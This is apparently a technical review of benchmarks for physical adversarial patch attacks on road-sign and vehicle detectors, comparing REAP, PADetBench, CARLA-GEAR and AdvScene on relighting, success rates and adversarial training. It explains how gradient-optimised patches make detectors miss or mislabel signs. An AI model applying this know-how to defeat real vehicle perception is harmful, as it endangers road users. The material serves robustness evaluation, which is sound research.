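A sign's paint can also distort the formula's estimate of the lighting. Suppose black lettering covers 15% of a white sign. The 20th and 80th percentiles then both fall on the white background, so $\alpha$ is close to zero. The patch becomes a nearly uniform pale square, and the detector appears robust to it. The effect on the overall score depends on how many such signs the benchmark contains.

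### Computing a patch through the transform

Almost any graphics software can draw a finished patch onto a photograph, but a gradient-based search for the patch needs a differentiable transform, one for which the computer can calculate how the output responds to a small change in the input. The detector receives only the finished photograph, so the search has to trace the effect of each patch pixel back through the drawing process.

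Each photograph pixel under the patch is a weighted average of the nearest patch pixels. If $p_k$ is a patch pixel and $x_j$ a pixel of the original photograph, the new pixel is

$$x'_j=m_j\sum_k w_{jk}(\alpha p_k+\beta)+(1-m_j)x_j,$$

where the weights $w_{jk}$ come from the geometric transform and $m_j$ is the mask after the same transform. The transformed mask takes values between 0 and 1 at the patch's edges, which makes the patch blend into the sign. The gradient of the detector's error $L$ with respect to a patch pixel is then

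$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_k}=\alpha\sum_j m_j w_{jk}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_j}.$$

On the dim sign in the example, $\alpha$ is 0.40, so a change to the patch changes the photograph only 40% as much as it would at full brightness. To make one patch for a whole class, the attack uses 50 photographs kept out of the test, each with its own transforms. It usually updates the patch 1,000 times.

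Without these gradients, the attacker would have to try patches and watch the detector's output, which usually takes far more attempts.

Adversarial training needs the gradients even more, because the developer has to keep attacking the detector as it learns. Hingun and colleagues also used their transforms for this, so the transforms had to be fast as well as differentiable. This ruled out some more detailed ways of matching the light. For example, the researchers decided against matching the full distribution of brightness values because it was slow and there was no clear way to carry the result over from the sign to the patch.

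This trade-off also affects attacks on other objects. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) covers camouflage that hides cars from detectors. It attributes earlier designs' poor performance in the physical world partly to unrealistic training images. To address this, it combines a differentiable renderer with one based on the physics of light.

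### Forty-four signs photographed twice

To check the transforms, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one from each REAP-S class, in four places with different lighting. They photographed each sign with and without an adversarial patch, which produced 44 pairs. For each pair, they drew the patch onto the photograph of the unpatched sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

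The error for the geometric transforms is based on the distance between the drawn patch's corners and the real ones. The relighting error is based on the difference in pixel values after the two patches were lined up using hand-marked corners, so a misplaced patch couldn't affect the colour result. Both are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes. The table shows the average error over the 44 pairs and the standard deviation between pairs.

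| What the test compared | Method | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Shift and scale only | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| Corners | Affine | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Corners | Perspective | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Colour | Percentiles | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Colour | Fitted polynomial | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Colour | Colour transfer | 0.117 | 0.035 |

Perspective was the most accurate geometric transform. Shifting and scaling alone had a larger average error and was much less consistent.

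The colour results are too close to show which method is best. The polynomial method fits a curve from the pixel values of a clean drawing to those of the real sign, and colour transfer matches the average and spread of those values. The percentile method beat the polynomial by 0.003, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. The researchers also tried several settings for both methods and reported each method's best result on these same 44 pairs. The percentile method is a reasonable choice because it is simple, but the test doesn't show that it is more realistic.

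The choice of method still affects the benchmark's results. With patches drawn on the signs, the detector Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 53.2% under the percentile method and 49.0% under colour transfer. We can't determine from the realism test which figure is closer to the truth. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles, as an early version of the benchmark did, would lower the detector's mAP to 48.1%.

An error of 0.110 is about 28 levels on the usual scale of 255. It includes the printer's errors as well as those of the relighting formula, because the comparison is with a photograph of a printed patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that, on average, 99.34% of pixels differed between three digital patches and their printed versions, but this count doesn't measure how large the differences are. The paper concludes that attackers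 must optimise patches in the physical world, but the count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The 3D-printed turtle of Athalye and colleagues is a counterexample, because it was optimised in software.

Corner and colour errors measure how closely a drawn patch resembles a real one, but they might not predict how differently a detector responds to the two. A more direct test would run the detector on the photograph with the drawn patch and the one with the real patch, then compare the outputs.

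### What the drawn patch leaves out

Hingun and colleagues approximate the effect of lighting on a sign because, they say, the true effect is unknown. Their appendices don't discuss shadows, glare, printing errors or blur.

REAP uses one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for the whole sign. If a shadow falls across half of the sign, the patch gets a compromise between the lighting of the two halves, so it is likely to be too bright in the shade and too dull in the sun. Glare causes a similar problem, because it can wash out part of a real patch while the drawn one stays visible.

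In night photographs, REAP can also draw a patch brighter than it would really look. US rules require regulatory signs to be lit or retroreflective (able to send headlight beams back towards the driver). An ordinary paper sticker isn't retroreflective, so it would look dark on a bright sign. REAP would draw it bright because it takes the patch's brightness from the sign.

Printing can change colours as well as reduce contrast. The relighting formula treats all colours alike, so the search can rely on a vivid colour that a printer can't produce. *TRAP* uses colour calibration to learn how each colour changes in print, but REAP has no equivalent step.

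The drawn patch can also be too sharp. If the camera was out of focus or moving, the sign is blurred but the patch isn't. And when the software shrinks a detailed patch to fit a distant sign, it computes each new pixel from only the four nearest patch pixels, whereas a camera would average all the detail that falls within that pixel. The software also draws the patch over anything in front of the sign, such as a branch.

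Sharp detail and unprintable colours make the drawn patch stronger than a real one. Attacks in REAP already fail on most signs, and these differences alone would make them even less successful in print. But the assumed size of stop signs may make the patches too small, which would understate how well the attacks work. Without photographs of the same patches on many more signs, it's hard to know which error is larger.

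Each photograph also fixes the camera's position, so REAP can't test whether a detector that misses a patched sign in one frame finds it in the next as a car approaches. The reconstructed scenes in *AdvScene* are meant to allow this test.

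## Synthetic road signs compared with real photographs

Before REAP, researchers commonly tested a patch by putting it on a clean drawing of a road sign and pasting both onto a street photograph. Hingun and colleagues ran this kind of test alongside their own, using the same detectors and attack. The patches did better on the drawings in every comparison, usually by more than 30 percentage points.

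The researchers concluded that patch attacks are less effective than people had believed, that results on drawings don't predict results on real signs, and that lighting affects the results more than geometry does. Their data support the conclusion about lighting, but the other two are too broad.

### The same attack on drawn and real signs

The experiment used three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO), each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attacker knew everything about the detector and made one patch per sign class. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it the wrong class.

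A small patch is 10 inches square, a medium one is 10 by 20 inches, and a large one consists of two medium patches. These patches cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the face of a 36-inch stop sign, the size assumed in REAP-S.

For the synthetic test, the researchers used one drawing per class. They placed it at a random position on a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees, using 2,000 different backgrounds per class. They compared the results with those on REAP-S, the 11-class version of the benchmark. They used this version because they couldn't find standard drawings for all 100 classes in REAP. The table shows attack success rates (ASR), averaged over the 11 classes.

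| Detector | Small, drawn | Small, real | Medium, drawn | Medium, real | Large, drawn | Large, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.3% | 56.1% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 38.4% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 77.3% | 23.5% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 81.7% | 34.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
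| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

Someone who tested only on drawn signs might decide that adversarial training isn't worthwhile for YOLOF. With small patches on drawn signs, the defended YOLOF looks as vulnerable as the undefended Faster R-CNN, but on real signs, attacks on it succeed only a third as often. One possible reason for the difference is that the detectors learned from photographs, so adversarial training exposed the defended ones to patches on real signs but not on drawn ones.

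The researchers' choice of confidence thresholds could also have widened the gap. They set them so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests (20% for Faster R-CNN). If drawings are easy to detect, the threshold has to be high for the detector to miss a fifth of them. Copies of one drawing probably get similar confidence scores, so many would score just above the threshold, where a small drop counts as a successful attack.

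An early version of the benchmark suggests that this isn't the main cause. Its thresholds were not matched in this way, and Faster R-CNN missed 11.8% of unpatched drawings and 16.2% of unpatched real signs. The small patch still succeeded on 49.6% of the drawings, compared with 24.7% of the real signs.

### Small patches are weak and large ones are not

Small patches failed on most real signs, even against undefended detectors. Medium patches succeeded more than half the time against two of the three, and large patches succeeded 82% to 86% of the time against all three.

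The harder version, REAP, shows the same pattern. On the undefended detectors, the small patch raised the false negative rate (FNR) by 11 to 18 points, and the large patch raised it by 46 to 54. For REAP-S, the paper's text gives an increase of 8 to 12 points with the small patch, but the increase calculated from its table is 23 to 32 points.

The earlier belief that patches work well came partly from physical tests with large patches. Hingun and colleagues point out that two previous studies of stop signs used patches close in size to REAP's large ones and also found high success rates. REAP's results are consistent with those studies, but also show that smaller patches do much worse. The researchers also argue that large patches are less of a threat because people would notice them. Someone who notices a patch may remove it, but a detector could fail many times before then.

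The paper concludes that clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on "less than 28% of the signs". The only result in the table close to this figure is 28.0%, for DINO with the small patch. The table's percentages are also averages over classes, not shares of signs. Weighting each class by its number of signs gives roughly 32% for Faster R-CNN, 30% for YOLOF and 26% for DINO.

A stronger attack removes even the DINO result. The researchers tried two attacks, each with two optimisers. DPatch increases the same error that the detector learned to reduce in training, including errors in the position of the box, while RP2 concentrates on making the detector give a wrong label. The main results use DPatch with projected gradient descent, which worked consistently against the defended detectors. It was not the best choice against any of the undefended ones. The appendix gives these average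 success rates for the small patch:

| Attack and optimiser | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, projected gradient descent (main results) | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| DPatch, Adam | 41.2% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| RP2, projected gradient descent | 37.9% | 45.4% | 31.6% |
| RP2, Adam | 39.0% | 48.0% | 31.2% |

A worst-case test should count the most successful attack on each detector, which gives rates of 41%, 48% and 32%. The choice of attack matters most for pentagonal signs on YOLOF, where one attack succeeded 41.4% of the time and another 84.3%.

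Hingun and colleagues contrast their results with attacks that make barely visible changes designed for a whole class of images, which succeed more than 90% of the time. The comparison is loose because those attackers can edit every pixel in the image file. An attacker with a 10-inch sticker controls only a small part of one sign, so one would expect a lower success rate.

The claim that adversarial training is an effective defence also depends on the size of the patch. The training nearly stopped the small patch on Faster R-CNN and DINO, but the large patch still succeeded 54% of the time on the defended Faster R-CNN and 64% on the defended YOLOF. It is unclear how much the training lowers performance on unpatched images. The paper's conclusion reports a loss of about 5 points of mAP, but none of the three detectors lost any mAP on REAP, and DINO gained 6 points.

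### A good guide to the ranking and a poor guide to the rate

To support the claim that synthetic results are "not predictive", Hingun and colleagues plotted each sign class's success rate on drawings against its rate on real signs. They saw "no clear relationship" between the two. Their appendix gives the numbers for two undefended detectors and the small patch:

| Sign class | Faster R-CNN, drawn | Faster R-CNN, real | YOLOF, drawn | YOLOF, real |
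|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% | 25.4% |
| Triangle | 99.5% | 65.7% | 100% | 58.7% |
| Upside-down triangle | 16.4% | 3.8% | 17.1% | 3.5% |
| Small diamond | 99.9% | 89.1% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Large diamond | 17.0% | 6.1% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
| Square | 100% | 80.1% | 100% | 65.6% |
| Small rectangle | 100% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Medium rectangle | 50.8% | 34.0% | 100% | 29.5% |
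| Large rectangle | 84.8% | 10.2% | 99.9% | 11.7% |
| Pentagon | about 39% | 26.0% | 100% | 41.4% |
| Octagon | 97.5% | 27.7% | 86.5% | 18.6% |

(The approximate pentagon figure is worked back from the average over all classes.)

A rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between class $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of classes, Spearman's version is

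$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For Faster R-CNN, the squared rank differences add up to 29.5, so $\rho = 1-177/1320\approx 0.87$. For YOLOF, with an adjustment for the many ties at 100%, it is about 0.85. Both correlations are strong, so there is a clear relationship after all. With only 11 classes, though, the estimates are imprecise, and a rough 95% confidence interval for Faster R-CNN runs from 0.5 to 0.97.

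But results on drawn signs are a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed on real ones. On YOLOF, seven classes reached 100% with drawn signs, but their rates on real signs ranged from 25% to 89%. For Faster R-CNN, circles and small diamonds were about one point apart on drawn signs and 63 points apart on real signs. Part of the problem is that the synthetic test is too easy for the attacker, so most classes score near 100% and the test can't distinguish between them.

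A synthetic test can help identify which signs to worry about, but engineers shouldn't use its percentages as estimates of risk, partly because they depend on the test's settings. Hingun and colleagues found that changing the range of rotations could shift the synthetic success rate by 20 to 40 points for many signs. REAP-S has no equivalent setting, because each photograph fixes the sign's size and angle.

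Much of the variation in results between real signs seems to come from their size. The small patch covers about 23% of a small rectangle, 9% of a medium one and 6% of a large one, and its success rate on Faster R-CNN falls from 62% to 34% to 10%. The class definitions probably matter too. A detector fails if it labels a small diamond as a large one, a mistake it can't make with circles because they have only one size class. A patch that hides the diamond's symbol could make this mistake more likely.

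Some of the attack success reported on REAP may come from covering part of the sign rather than from the adversarial pattern. Hingun and colleagues don't report results for a plain patch of the same size. A blank patch drawn on REAP's signs would be an easy control, like the plain squares that D'Urso and colleagues printed.

### How much of the gap comes from lighting

Hingun and colleagues changed one transform at a time when they tested the patches on real signs, to see which part of the drawing process matters most. A lower mAP means a more successful attack.

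| How the patch is drawn | Faster R-CNN mAP | YOLOF mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective and relighting (default) | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Affine instead of perspective | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| Shift and scale only | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Perspective without relighting | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Removing the relighting had by far the largest effect, raising the attack success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. This is expected, since relighting lowers the patch's contrast. Lighting also mattered more than geometry in the early version of the benchmark, which used YOLOv5 instead of YOLOF.

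Geometry still matters for some signs. With shifting and scaling alone, Faster R-CNN's mAP on small diamonds fell from 53.3% to 39.1%, although its average over all classes fell by only about 3 points. The percentiles used in the relighting formula also matter. YOLOF's mAP was 44.3% with the 10th and 90th percentiles and 50.4% with the 30th and 70th.

The lighting result explains at most part of why synthetic tests overestimate attack success, although Hingun and colleagues say that it explains the overestimate. With the small patch, the gap between drawn and real signs was 34 points for Faster R-CNN and 50 for YOLOF. The effect of relighting was less than half the gap in both cases.

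Even that comparison is loose, because removing the relighting doesn't recreate the synthetic test. It puts a full-contrast patch on a real sign that may be dim or faded. In the synthetic test, as the researchers describe it, nothing dims either the patch or the drawing, so the two match. The tests differ in several other ways too:

| Difference | Drawn signs | Real signs | Does an experiment isolate it? |
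|---|---|---|---|
| Sign image | Clean drawing | Photographed sign, with wear and shadows | No |
| Variety | One design per class | Many designs in some classes | No |
| Lighting | No adjustment | Patch adjusted to match the sign | Only for the patch |
| Pose | Flat rotation up to 15 degrees | Actual angle in the photograph | Only for the patch |
| Images used to make the patch | Drawings on 50 backgrounds | 50 photographs of real signs | Yes, for defended detectors |

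Variety among the signs could help explain the gap between synthetic and real results. The circle class in REAP-S includes every kind of round sign in the benchmark, and one patch has to work on all of them, while in the synthetic test it has to work on only one drawing. Circles also show one of the largest gaps, with a success rate of 99% on drawings and 26% on real signs for Faster R-CNN.

The last row of the table relies on an experiment that the researchers ran for another purpose, in which they tested patches made on drawings on real signs. Against the defended Faster R-CNN, these patches succeeded 43.9% of the time on drawings and 2.7% on real signs, where patches made on real signs succeeded 5.1% of the time. The defended YOLOF shows a similar drop, from 73.4% to 12.2%. For these two detectors, nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the signs used in the test rather than the images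 used to make the patch. There is no matching result for undefended detectors.

A fuller experiment would change the synthetic test into the realistic one in stages. The tester could start with a drawing, tilt it to match a real sign's pose, dim it to match the light, then replace it with the photographed sign, measuring the success rate at each stage.

None of this proves that the rates on REAP-S match those of printed patches, because the patches on its real signs are still digital. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that, in digital experiments, an original patch and a simple imitation of its physical appearance performed about equally well in the same position, contrary to what the researchers had seen in the real world. Matching a patch's physical appearance digitally may therefore not be enough to reproduce its real-world effect.

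### Checking for weak attacks

The low success rates against defended detectors surprised Hingun and colleagues, who looked for signs that their attacks were too weak. They made a separate patch for each individual sign, and also tried patches made for other detectors. These are the success rates on REAP-S with the small patch:

| Attack | Defended Faster R-CNN | Defended YOLOF | Defended DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
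| One patch per class | 5.1% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| One patch per sign | 16.0% | 28.2% | 2.7% |
| Best patch made for another detector | 7.0% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The 17.7% for YOLOF is higher than the 12.7% in the main results because it comes from RP2, which worked better on that detector.

Patches made separately for each sign succeeded most often, as expected, though a real attacker couldn't make them. Hingun and colleagues treat these success rates as an upper bound for every weaker attacker. A perfect search would give such a bound, but this one made only 100 updates per patch instead of the usual 1,000, and even that took about a week on a graphics processor. A longer search could find more failures, as happened with the random-transform defence that Sitawarin and colleagues broke.

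One result also resembles a sign of masked gradients. On the defended Faster R-CNN, a patch made for the defended YOLOF succeeded 7.0% of the time, while a patch made with full access to the defended Faster R-CNN succeeded 5.1% of the time.

A harmless explanation is that a patch made for another detector might carry over better to new signs, since the attacker makes each class patch on 50 images and uses it on many others. The jump to 16.0% with individual patches also suggests that the gradients are usable. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the robustness, though the class-wide attack clearly wasn't the strongest possible.

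The researchers also added random colour changes and noise while making the patches, hoping to make them work on more signs. This made almost no difference, and the FNR for the undefended Faster R-CNN on REAP stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%. They "tentatively conclude" that the defended detectors really are robust on this task, and say the result needs more research.

### A detector that improves when attacked

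Oddly, the defended DINO detected a larger share of signs with patches than without. On REAP-S, its FNR fell from 6.1% on unpatched signs to 1.1% with the small patch. On REAP, it fell from 9.4% to 1.8% with the small patch and 3.6% with the large one.

Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the patches it saw in training, and they write on their conference poster that adversarial training in general seems to overfit to the attack. The detector may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, because patches appeared on signs during training. If so, a patch would make a small or faded sign easier to find.

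If so, the 1.1% is misleading as a measure of worst-case performance. An attacker can always leave a sign alone, so the worst case can't be better than the unpatched result of 6.1%. The 0.1% attack success rate has a related weakness, because it leaves out the signs the detector missed to begin with.

The detector's mAP on REAP-S was 65.7% without patches, 75.1% with one patch per class and 63.7% with one per sign. The patches made for a whole class therefore helped this detector, but the search can find patches for individual signs that hurt it slightly.

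Hingun and colleagues also ran a test in which they covered each sign's whole face. The defended DINO missed or mislabelled only 1.9% of small diamonds but 94.6% of large ones, and 9.0% of small rectangles but all the large ones. The detector seems to recognise a sign's outline and then nearly always label it as the smaller size. Its apparent robustness on small diamonds comes from a default label that happens to be correct, which the benchmark scores the same as real recognition.

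Two tests would help determine what the detector learned. One would put the same patches on walls and parked vans and count how often DINO reports a sign there. The other would put random patterns on real signs and check whether these also make DINO more accurate.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a stronger attack or defence tested on REAP's own signs, so the later evidence is indirect. In the closest study, *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, Sya'ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo used REAP's relighting formula on Indonesian road signs. They trained an image generator to turn simple hand-drawn sketches, such as a star or a car, into patches that look like ordinary graffiti.

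On 176 test images, the patches lowered the mAP of YOLOv8x, a newer detector, from 88.5% to 81.4% and its recall from 98.6% to 88.9%. The unaltered sketches lowered mAP to 86.0%, so about a third of the drop in mAP came from having any sketch on the sign. Sya'ban and colleagues call the relative fall in mAP, 8.02%, an attack success rate, but it isn't comparable with REAP's rates, which are based on counts of signs. The modest effect fits REAP's results for small patches, though these patches also had to keep looking like sketches, which probably made them weaker.

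A printed attack in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had a stronger effect. The researchers used RP2 to design two horizontal bars that covered about 19% of a speed limit sign, close to the share of a stop sign that REAP's medium patch covers. They photographed the sign from four distances and ran four classifiers on the photographs. The ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions with the researchers' defence were right in 12. The ordinary classifiers' failure rate of about 63% is a little above REAP-S's 38% to 56% for medium patches on undefended detectors. But all 16 results come from one sign at four distances, and classifiers have an easier job than detectors because they don't have to find the sign.

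*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept consistently high success rates after printing and in real scenes. That would be evidence against the idea that realistic conditions make patches weak in general. Comparing its attack with the older ones in REAP would require running both on the same signs with patches of the same size.

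*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences much more broadly, covering 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Its 94,000 images are for detecting pedestrians, so they can't show whether adversarial training protects sign detectors as well as REAP suggests. It also reports that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor measure of how well it protects the detector, and this finding would still apply to a future test on signs.

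## Simulators and reconstructed scenes

REAP draws its patches onto existing photographs, so a tester can't move the camera closer to a sign or see the same sign in the rain. A simulator generates the road, objects and light from a computer model, so the tester can rerun a scene and change only the attack, angle, distance or weather.

Outdoor tests can't be repeated exactly, so one pattern may seem to beat another because of a shadow. To avoid this problem, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks on object detectors, entirely in simulation, but its results describe a simulated world. *AdvScene* rebuilds real places from photographs and checks its results against printed patches.

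### One scene, many attacks

PADetBench runs in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Many of the attacks on vehicles wrap a pattern around the whole car, while most of those on people began as flat patches.

For each attack, Lian and colleagues generated 7,200 images by combining three objects, three places, ten kinds of weather, five distances, eight directions and two camera elevations. They also made smaller sets that vary one condition at a time. Running every detector on every set took 8,256 evaluations. Nearly all of these concern cars and people, and a small extension covers traffic signs.

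Every attack has two controls with the same camera positions and light. One shows the unaltered object, and the other has random noise instead of an optimised pattern. The main measure is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lian and colleagues calculate the attack success rate from it:

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{\text{recall under attack}}{\text{recall on clean images}}$$

In this rate, an object that the detector finds only under attack cancels out one that it loses, so the rate can be negative. REAP uses a slightly different rate, which counts the objects a detector loses.

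Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. YOLOX detected slightly more people with 11 of the 12 attack patterns than without them, perhaps because a bright pattern makes a person stand out.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because their designers optimised them for three-dimensional objects. The patches for people were much less effective when they covered only the front of the body, so the researchers spread them over the whole surface. The benchmark therefore tests some of these attacks in a stronger form than a single printed patch.

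### How much random noise can do

The vehicle results look different when compared with the noise control. The table shows recall for five of the detectors, using ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle attacks. The last two columns give the results of the ASR formula for the noise and for the attack.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | ASR of noise | ASR of ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
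| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% | 56% | 69% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 43% | 68% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 95.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 9% | 47% |
| DINO | 97.5% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 8% | 9% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 6% | 7% |

The effect of an optimised pattern is clearest with Sparse R-CNN, where noise has little effect and ACTIVE nearly halves recall. With DETR and Faster R-CNN, noise alone produces more than half of the drop. Noise lowers Faster R-CNN's recall more than five of the eight vehicle attacks do, yet all five have a positive success rate under the benchmark's formula. A success rate measured only against clean images therefore includes damage that an unoptimised pattern could also do.

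The success rate also depends on the choice of measure. The paper reports a success rate above 70% for ACTIVE, but the highest value in its recall table is 69%. When the rate is calculated from mAP instead of recall, ACTIVE reaches 92% on DETR and random noise reaches 82%.

The benchmark uses ready-made patterns, many of them designed against older detectors, instead of computing a new one for each detector. For the newer models, this is a transfer attack like APRICOT's, so it gives only a loose upper bound on their robustness. DINO and YOLOv8 look almost immune in this test, and Lian and colleagues single out the YOLO family as robust. Large patches that Hingun and colleagues made specifically for the undefended DINO usually succeeded on road signs. Detecting signs and detecting cars are different tasks, but DINO's 9% here is no evidence that it would resist a pattern made for it.

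### Hard conditions and visual realism

Lian and colleagues found that most attacks were weaker than their original papers had reported. They attribute this partly to newer detectors and partly to the wider range of conditions. When they removed bad weather, night scenes and long distances, several attacks became more effective against YOLOv7.

Their results for Faster R-CNN show the opposite pattern. ACTIVE's success rate was 68% over the full range of conditions, but 43%, 25% and 22% in the small sets that vary only the weather, the place and the distance, respectively. The detector found 98% to 99% of clean cars in the small sets, compared with 85% in the full one. The attack may succeed less often in the small sets because their other conditions are easy, so it has to lower the detector's confidence further to make it miss a car. Difficult conditions can weaken both the attack and the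 detector, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the detector.

Lian and colleagues don't appear to have checked any of these results against photographs of real cars or people carrying the same patterns. To argue that their images are realistic, they invite readers to pick out the simulated ones from a set of pictures, then reveal that the game engine produced all of them. This shows that the images can look convincing to people, but a detector may still respond differently to a simulated pattern than to a painted one, because adversarial patterns often rely on details that people ignore.

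The benchmark is still useful for comparing attacks because it tests every attack with the same simulated light and camera. But even the ranking could change outdoors if one attack's pattern relies on colours that a printer or paint can't reproduce.

### Making the patch inside the simulator

*CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, uses the same simulator but can compute a new patch for the model under test. It puts patches on roadside billboards or the back of a truck, and generates test images for four tasks: labelling every pixel, detecting objects in 2D, detecting them in 3D with a pair of cameras, and estimating depth from one image.

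The tool drives a camera-equipped car to random positions around a blank billboard, with other vehicles and pedestrians nearby. It records each image along with the exact positions of the camera and billboard. An optimiser then uses those positions to draw a trial patch onto the images, measures the model's error and improves the patch. The simulator puts the finished patch on the billboard and generates new images of the scene.

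The optimiser therefore applies a simple differentiable transform to the patch, while the final test uses the simulator's own rendering. If the two differ much, the patch will be weaker in the test than it was during optimisation, just as a printed patch can be weaker than the digital version.

Nesti and colleagues also ran several patch defences on these images and found that the defences' results can vary between scenes. A simulator makes such comparisons easier. It can also let a car act on its vision model's output. This matters because a model's error doesn't necessarily affect the whole driving system, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*.

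### Rebuilding a real place from photographs

*AdvScene* keeps the movable camera but replaces the simulator's artificial streets with reconstructions of real scenes. It works in five steps:

1. The tester photographs an object and its surroundings from many positions, without a patch. Software estimates where the camera was for each photograph.
2. The software builds the scene out of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and opacity until the scene, drawn from each camera position, matches the photograph taken there. This technique is called 3D Gaussian splatting, and it can also draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.
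3. The tester picks one view, the anchor view, and uses an existing attack to compute a patch for it. The result is a flat image of the object with the patch on it.
4. The software attaches that patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction.
5. The tester moves the virtual camera, draws the patched scene from each new position and runs the model on every image.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the only picture of the patch is a flat image from the anchor view. Many three-dimensional arrangements would match that image but look wrong from any other viewpoint. For example, the patch could float in front of a sign or spill onto the wall behind it.

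The software therefore combines two kinds of blob. It keeps the blobs that already form the object's surface and changes only their colour and opacity, which preserves the object's shape. These blobs are too coarse to show a detailed pattern, so the software also adds many new ones. To place them, it estimates the depth of the nearest visible surface under the patch and fits a plane to it. The new blobs start on this plane and can move only a short distance along it or away from it.

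It then adjusts the blobs to make the patch look right in the anchor view. The error it reduces there is the average colour difference inside the patch,

$$\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\lVert I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p M(p)},$$

where $I$ is the image drawn from the reconstruction, $I^{\star}$ is the flat patched image, and $M$ is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A matching term penalises any change outside the patch. The software also draws the scene from other positions and penalises changes wherever the patch shouldn't be visible.

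The researchers removed these parts one at a time. Without the new blobs, the error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, so the existing surface was too coarse. Removing the checks from other positions made almost no difference to the measured errors. These tests compare colours and depths, so they don't show which parts matter for reproducing the attack's effect on a model.

### The operational envelope

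Most patch tests report one success rate. *AdvScene* instead maps the conditions in which a fixed patch works, which its developers call the patch's operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one set of viewing conditions, $\Theta$ is the range of conditions tested, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under those conditions. The attacker chooses the patch but not $\theta$, and so cannot pick the most favourable camera angle.

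In the large experiments, $\theta$ has nine parts. Three describe which way the camera points, three describe its position relative to the object, and three describe its zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image. The researchers tried 91 values of each part, with three slightly varied images per value, for 2,457 views per scene. They varied one part at a time, so the map covers nine lines through the envelope rather than the whole region. A patch that works at a longer distance and at a steeper angle might still fail when both change together.

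The tests covered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. Targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label, worked best near the anchor view, and their success rate fell sharply as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered less, because it rotates the patch in the image without shrinking or hiding it. Larger patches worked better but lost their effect in the same kinds of view.

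The envelope was lopsided in the street scenes because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Moving the camera one way from the anchor view shows the sign at a more oblique angle, and moving it the other way shows it at a less oblique one. The YOLOv8 and RT-DETR detectors also failed in different ranges of views, so a test from a single position could make them look equally robust.

For attacks that only need the model to miss an object or mislabel it, the researchers subtract the failure rate measured without a patch. This removes failures caused by a difficult view, but not those caused by the patch covering part of the object. Removing those too would require a comparison with a plain or random patch, like the noise control in PADetBench.

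The narrow envelopes also depend on how the researchers made the patches. They optimised each patch from the anchor view alone, using expectation over transformation (EOT) to imitate other views. An attacker with access to the object could photograph it from 50 positions and optimise the patch for all of them, which would probably widen the envelope. A narrow envelope is therefore good evidence about the patch tested, but weaker evidence about the best patch an attacker could make.

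However, these patches had an advantage over a mass-produced sticker, because the researchers made each one for a particular object in a particular place. When they tried a patch made for one book on books in other scenes, the targeted success rate fell almost to the level without a patch.

### Checking the reconstruction against printed patches

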